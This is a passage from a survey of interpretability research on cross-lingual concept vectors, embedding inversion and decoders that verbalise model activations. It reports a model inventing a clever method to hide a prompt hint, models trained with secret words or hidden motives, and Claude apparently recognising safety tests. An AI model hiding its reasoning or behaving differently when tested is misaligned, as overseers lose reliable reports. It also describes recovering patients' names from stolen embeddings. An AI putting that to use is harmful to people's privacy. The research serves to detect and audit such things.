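The study by Scherbakov and colleagues covers far more concepts than the others, and more abstract ones. It contrasts 1,036 concepts, such as honesty or compassion, with their opposites. For each concept, the researchers took the average internal vector of stories about it and subtracted the average for stories about its opposite. When they calculated this vector from four languages and tested it on the fifth, stories about the concept scored higher than stories about its opposite more than 99 percent of the time for the typical concept. A small difference between languages remained, with the contrast for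 Mandarin stories shifted by 9 to 12 percent of the concept vector's length.

The researchers also tried to steer Qwen3-8B with the vectors in seven languages, the five from the stories plus Korean and Arabic. They chose 20 concepts and added each vector while the model answered everyday questions, such as one about its favourite season. Another language model then rated, from 0 to 2, how clearly the answers expressed the concept.

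| Language of the question | Mildest setting | Middle setting | Strongest setting | Text in another script, middle setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, German, Spanish | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0% |
| Mandarin | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 42% |
| Russian, Korean, Arabic | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 61% |

Steering failed almost completely. At the two higher settings, the model scored only on the concept of using the first person, where it had repeated "I". But the calculation that set the doses used a scale 10 to 16 times larger than in the main steering experiment, so even the mildest dose was at least twice as strong as the strongest one there. In that experiment, the same model reached 1.24 out of 2 on a score that combined expression of the concept, relevance and fluency. Since steering failed in English too, the table provides little evidence about whether concepts carry over between languages.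 It does show that the same kind of vector that identifies a concept almost perfectly can turn a model's answers into nonsense. A fair test would repeat the experiment in all seven languages at the doses that worked in the main experiment.

### From words to sentences

Nearly all of this evidence concerns single words, usually nouns, or short phrases. Researchers have good reason to start with these, because a word such as "lemon" has an obvious translation, often fits in one or two tokens, and leaves little doubt about which vector to replace. Dumas and colleagues chose concepts that many languages express in one word. They point out that they did not test the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of solitude and closeness to nature when alone in the woods.

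A sentence is harder because the model spreads it over many vectors. To represent "The man bit the dog", the model needs concepts for the man, the dog and biting, and a record of who bit whom. If the model still translated the sentence correctly after an experimenter replaced "dog" with an averaged concept, that would show that the concept fits into a sentence, but not that the model represents the roles in the same way in every language. The comparison of active features doesn't settle this either, because it counts a feature as active if it responds anywhere in a paragraph. A paragraph about a man biting a dog could therefore have a high overlap with one about a dog biting a man.

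Some results suggest that context strengthens the shared code. In *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) noticed that English and French texts shared more features as the texts got longer. Because longer texts might trigger more features by accident, they compared only the first sentences of matching paragraphs, and then only the last. The last sentences usually overlapped more with their translations than the first sentences did, while in unrelated paragraphs the last sentences overlapped less. Jermyn and Gurnee think that the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes more text, though they present this as a preliminary finding.

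Researchers have also begun to apply patching to whole sentences. Laiyk and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Lasnier and colleagues used it to divide sentence translation into identifying the target language and producing a sentence with the same meaning. Each task depended on its own small set of attention heads. Language and meaning seem to be partly separable for sentences as well as for words. But attention heads move information between the vectors of many tokens, so this result could hold even if no single vector contained the sentence's meaning.

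## Decoders that put internal states into words

OmniSONAR's decoder writes a sentence from a vector, and anyone with the original sentence can check the result. Researchers now train decoders to do something similar with a language model's internal vectors, called activations. Activations have no original sentence, and nobody has a list of their contents to check the decoder's text against. An activation may reflect the text so far, what the model is about to write, or something the model learned in training. The decoder is also a language model, so it can write something plausible about almost any vector.

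The easiest readings to check are those of vectors that do come from a known text.

### Recovering a text from its vector

Search services often store an embedding of each document in a database and keep the documents elsewhere. Embeddings are sentence vectors from encoders trained to put related texts close together. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) asked in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* whether someone who obtained the embeddings could reconstruct the documents.

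Such an attacker can't run the encoder backwards but can run it forwards on any text. With e for the stolen vector and φ for the encoder, the task is to find the text x with the highest value of

cos(φ(x), e)

No program can try every text, so Morris and colleagues trained one network to guess the text from the stolen vector e and another to correct the guess. The corrector receives e, the vector of the current guess, the difference between the two, and the words of the guess. It writes a new guess, the encoder turns this into a vector, and the cycle repeats up to 50 times. The strongest version carries several guesses from each round into the next, choosing those whose vectors lie closest to e.

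The table shows the percentage of texts that the method recovered word for word.

| Texts and encoder | Average tokens | First guess | 50 corrections | 50 corrections, several candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, GTR | 32 | 0.0 | 40.6 | 92.0 |
| Web pages, OpenAI's encoder | 32 | 0.0 | 14.8 | 60.9 |
| Web pages, OpenAI's encoder | 81 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

The method recovered 89 percent of patients' full names from short clinical notes, but it also turned "Rhona Arntson" into "Rhona Arpson". In all three rows of the last column, the average cosine between the recovered text's vector and the stolen one was 0.99, so the recovered text can be wrong even when the vectors nearly match. An attacker can be confident that the text is right only if the cosine is exactly 1, since two different texts rarely share a vector.

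Adding a little random noise to the vectors cut the BLEU score of the recovered texts to 13 percent of its original value but reduced search quality by only 2 percent. Recovering the exact wording seems to depend on small differences between vectors that search does not need. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) re-examines noise as a defence, and *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) extends the attack to newer commercial encoders.

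### Matching two encoders without examples

A decoder trained for one encoder normally can't decode another's vectors. For instance, each of the five networks in Google's 2014 ensemble encoded sentences in its own way. But *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, a method that converts one encoder's vectors into another's without needing any text that both have encoded.

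This can work only if the two spaces have something in common. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Jha and colleagues summarise as the conjecture that all sufficiently large vision models converge on the same representation. Jha and colleagues propose a stronger version for text, in which networks trained for the same purpose on the same kind of data become so alike that a program can learn to translate between their representations from unmatched examples.

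Imagine two maps of a country, one of them rotated, with dots for the towns and no names. If the towns lie unevenly, a reader can match them by the pattern of distances. vec2vec learns a function F1 that converts vectors from the first space to the second, and F2 for the way back. Part of the training reduces the error of a round trip:

|F2(F1(x)) − x|²

F1 and F2 could recover the original vector without preserving meaning in between, because F1 could turn every sentence about rain into one about snow and F2 could turn it back. Training therefore also preserves the similarities between vectors, which such a swap would usually disturb. Separate networks learn to distinguish converted vectors from real ones, while the converter learns to produce vectors that they misclassify.

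Jha and colleagues tested vec2vec, which converts one encoder's vectors into another's, on 20 ordered pairs of encoders. They searched for each converted vector's match among 8,192 real ones. Six pairs, all among three encoders built on the network BERT, matched almost perfectly without conversion, so vec2vec's high scores on them are uninformative. For the other 14, the success rate was practically zero without conversion and between 82 and 100 percent with it. These encoders evidently arrange texts in similar patterns.

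The training and test texts were both questions and answers based on Wikipedia. On tweets, the success rate stayed above 90 percent for most pairs, but medical notes were much harder. For conversions from GTR to the encoder E5, the success rate dropped from 84 percent on tweets to 1 percent on medical notes, where the right vector ranked 1,414th on average. That is still better than chance, which would put it around 4,096th. The average cosine between converted and correct vectors only fell from 0.83 to 0.82, so cosines alone would not have revealed the failure. The training was also unstable, and the researchers kept the best of several runs.

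The hypothesis that networks in general converge on one picture of the world goes beyond these results. All the encoders learned from human writing and serve similar purposes, so they could share a pattern because certain words and topics occur together in text. The tests also used English texts, so they provide limited evidence for a code shared across languages.

### Asking questions about an activation

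In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, the task of answering questions about a model's activations in plain language. Their training data consist of artificial conversations that include an instruction for how the assistant should behave, such as talking like a pirate. A copy of the model receives activations from the conversation and learns to answer questions whose correct answers follow from the instruction, such as "What is the assistant's tone?"

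*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) broadened this training by adding yes-or-no questions about the sentiment, language or truth of a text, and a task in which the decoder predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the ones the activations come from. The "activation oracles" are copies of the model under study, trained further on about a million examples in all. To insert an activation, the program scales it and adds it to the oracle's own vector at a placeholder in the question.

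One test used 20 models, each trained by other researchers to help a user guess a secret word without writing it. The word was not in the prompt either. The oracle named it 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best competing method that looks inside the model. On another task, finding instructions that reach the model in encoded form, it scored 59 percent against 52. The oracle had never trained on activations from such models. But it doesn't signal when it may be wrong, because it was never trained to express doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists made-up and vague answers among the problems that make oracles hard to use, and tries to reduce them with better conversations and activations from several layers.

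*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) limits what the decoder receives so that people can inspect what an answer is based on. An encoder compares each activation with 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and passes on only the 16 strongest. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't select concepts to fit an expected answer. The first stage of training uses web pages cut into passages of three 16-token stretches. The model under study, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, processes the first two stretches, and the decoder predicts the third from the concepts active in the second. The decoder then trains on questions about what the model assumes about a user, such as whether the user is employed.

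In one experiment, researchers asked Llama for the 9,950th prime number and others near it, and included the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked Llama whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to make up a clever method. The concept decoder and a LatentQA decoder revealed the hint far more often than Llama did. The concept decoder did best without its 16-concept limit, so the limit, which makes its answers easier to inspect, also made them less accurate.

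### From a vector to text and back

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), described by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, don't need the training examples with known answers that question-answering decoders require. They in effect reverse the 2014 translator, which passed a sentence through a vector, by turning a vector into text and then reconstructing the vector from that text.

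One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description z of up to 500 tokens. Another copy, the reconstructor, receives only z and has to produce h. With R for the reconstructor, training reduces the average of

|h − R(z)|²

The researchers report the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the reconstructor's error divided by the error from always predicting the average activation. If predicting the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the share is 0.7. The reconstructor learns by ordinary backpropagation. To train the verbaliser, the program samples several descriptions of the same activation and rewards those that lead to better reconstructions.

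This formula doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries Claude had written of the text before each activation, and later penalised the verbaliser for drifting from that style. The share of variance explained rose from 0.3 to 0.4 after this first stage to 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. To test whether the two copies had developed a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor relies mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

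Anthropic used the method to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They then found examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. In another test, an automated auditor had to find a hidden motive that a model had been trained to have. Without access to the training data that had implanted the motive, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and less than 3 percent of the time without them, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

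The descriptions also contain invented details. For a couplet about a carrot, one description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's theme were right more often than names and quotations, and that statements recurring at several tokens were more reliable. Reconstruction improved during training, but the rate of false statements stayed about the same.

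Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction can't rule such errors out, because it shows only that the description contains enough information to pick out the activation, and a false description can do that too. A courier sent to "the doctor's house" will find it if everyone in the village calls it that, even if the owner is a retired dentist. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true statements usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether a single statement was true.

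*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward instead. Squared error treats a description as a guess at one average activation, the weakness that made regression fail in the Large Concept Model. Suppose one description fits activations of 1 and −1 equally often, while another fits 0 half the time and 1.41 or −1.41 a quarter of the time each. The best guess for both is 0, with an average squared error of 1, so they earn the same reward even though they mean different things. Lek and colleagues reward the verbaliser for the whole range of activations that a description allows. In tests on three model families, this slowed the growth of invented details while keeping the benefits of the original training.

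### Whose knowledge is in the answer?

Even a correct answer may not come from what the model computed. The decoder may have worked out the input text from the activations and answered from that. The secret shortcut to the prime number, for instance, was in the prompt, so the decoder could have found it this way. The decoder may also have relied on its own knowledge of the world.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, compared decoders with a baseline that received only the input text. They used the kinds of questions that earlier work had used as evidence for such decoders, such as which currency a country has. For Llama 3.1, a LatentQA decoder and the baseline, Llama itself, both averaged 64 percent. For Ministral, the baseline averaged 68 percent and the decoder 61. The researchers also trained a network to recover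 the input text from the activations. On most of the questions, Llama answered about as accurately from the recovered text as the decoder did from the activations, so these tests show only that the activations preserve the input.

A better test uses facts that the experimenters put into the model themselves. Li and colleagues trained a model on biographies of invented people, then gave it questions that identified them only by name. The decoder had to supply six kinds of detail, such as the person's country or favourite food.

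| Invented people's details | Which model learned them | LatentQA decoder's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Typical of the person's name | the model under study | 1–72% |
| Shuffled among the people | the model under study | 0–8% |
| Made up, like the names | the model under study | 0% |
| Made up, like the names | only the decoder | 12–45% |

The decoder did well on some details when a stereotype about the name would give the answer, and failed when it wouldn't. In the last row, the decoder supplied "facts" about people the model under study had never encountered. Each detail had at most ten possible values, so some of these answers could be lucky guesses, but the decoder could only have learned the made-up values from its own training.

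Li and colleagues also trained Ministral to decode Llama's activations. It scored between 0 and 20 percent on the six kinds of question, while Llama's own decoder had scored between 41 and 84 percent. Any geometry the two models share was not enough for Ministral to decode Llama's activations well.

Activation oracles did better in a similar test with shuffled facts. Karvonen and colleagues report scores of about 14 percent for models with open weights, up from 5 percent without oracle training, and 35 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5. They suggest that the decoders are not the only reason for the low scores, because the models under study answered more than 80 percent of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance when the same questions required a yes or no. The facts may therefore not have been firmly present in the activations. Together with the secret-word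 results, these scores show that a decoder can extract information that is not in the input, though not reliably.

NLAs have a similar problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noticed that descriptions sometimes quote sentences from the input word for word, though the 500-token limit prevents them from repeating a long text in full. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) point out that a verbaliser could satisfy the training objective by repeating the input. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the descriptions report anything beyond the input.

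They also designed tests with known answers. In one, the language model Qwen3-8B had to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, it was more accurate from NLA descriptions than from the text itself, the input-only baseline. But the text did contain the information, since Claude Opus 4.8 inferred it from the text far more accurately than Qwen did from the descriptions. Training might also have taught the verbaliser to comment on style and period, which Qwen doesn't do unprompted. Ruling this out would require giving the same training to a model that receives only text.

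Training NLAs for longer doesn't necessarily help. They improved on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests in the first 100 rounds, then got worse at revealing a book's period and the methods behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true statements reduced false ones, but the descriptions became vague when the researchers used this reward throughout training. The reward worked better when they used it only in a short final stage.

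Decoders are weakest at explaining what caused a model's behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether a predictor could tell if editing a prompt would change what a model did. None of three tools that read activations, including NLAs, improved on a predictor that had only the transcript. When an edit did change the behaviour, the NLA descriptions explicitly stated a cause in only 0.6 percent of cases. They often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour without linking them causally.

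### Changing the vector, then changing the words

If a decoder reads the vector, changing the vector should change the decoder's output even when the input stays the same. Huang and colleagues gave Llama the message "Hi." and added vectors for 58 concepts, such as oceans or denim, to its activations. Their decoder named the added concept much more often than a LatentQA decoder did, or than Llama did when asked directly. "Hi." contains no hint of denim, so the decoder can't have inferred it from the input. But the added vectors were strong and artificial, and a decoder that detects them may still miss a faint natural signal. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same idea to word analogies like Hinton's example of Paris and Rome, and reports that NLA descriptions reflect how the vectors combine.

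Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this check to study whether Claude Opus 4.6 represents a safety test as a test without mentioning it. NLA descriptions suggested this in 26 percent of the problems in one coding benchmark and in less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. Such descriptions became more frequent when the researchers added a vector associated with being tested, and rarer when they subtracted it. More realistic prompts also tended to make them rarer. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use. But they argue that the results don't show that the model believes it is being tested, because a state representing only the artificial style of a prompt would respond to all these changes in the same way.

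The researchers also tested whether editing a description could change Claude's behaviour. Claude had to complete a rhyme after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and "carrot" with "cheese", ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the resulting vectors to Claude's activation. Like activation patching, this tests whether later layers use the information. Claude's line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of the completions were odd.

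The edit contained the word "mouse", so it may simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. Claude was told to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It usually gave an even number. After the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference vector, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. Neither word names a number, so the vector must have affected how the model used the information about the reward. Šekrst and Geld again propose a weaker reading, that adding the vector works like adding an instruction to the prompt.

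### Two readings of the same activation

Separately trained decoders should agree if each describes an activation accurately and fairly completely. NLAs, activation oracles and the logit lens all produce text from an activation alone, so *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares them by giving a monitor the text from each. Disagreement between two decoders is only weak evidence that one is wrong. An oracle answers a question, while an NLA describes the activation without being given one, so both texts could be true but cover different parts of the activation. Neither would then be complete, and a monitor that read only one would miss what the other reports.

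A decoder's failure to mention a concept is also poor evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that miss particular concepts because of further training, and notes that an activation can contain a concept even if the oracle can't put it into words.

Agreement between decoders would be more convincing if they had less in common. They often start as copies of the same model and train on similar web text, so they can produce the same wrong description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore compared NLA descriptions with features from a separately trained network of a different kind, and generally found strong agreement. Features tend to be broad, though, so they can support the theme of a description without confirming its details.

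Huang and colleagues can compare their decoder's answers with the concepts it received. Llama's refusals of harmful requests usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder's answers named legal liability about half the time. A concept whose label included "legal or formal contexts" was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases. The label came from a separate procedure, so the agreement is some evidence for the decoder's answers. But the label also covers full stops and references to future events, and the decoder's answers depend on the same concepts, so the match may explain where the answers came from without explaining why Llama refused.

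They had better evidence about a mistake in arithmetic. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and times and dates came up in about 30 percent of the decoder's answers about such comparisons. Date-related concepts were among the most active more than 90 percent of the time. As dates, 9/11 does come after 9/9. In 2024 Meng and colleagues had already traced these errors to neurons that respond to dates, and Llama got the comparisons right when they suppressed those neurons.
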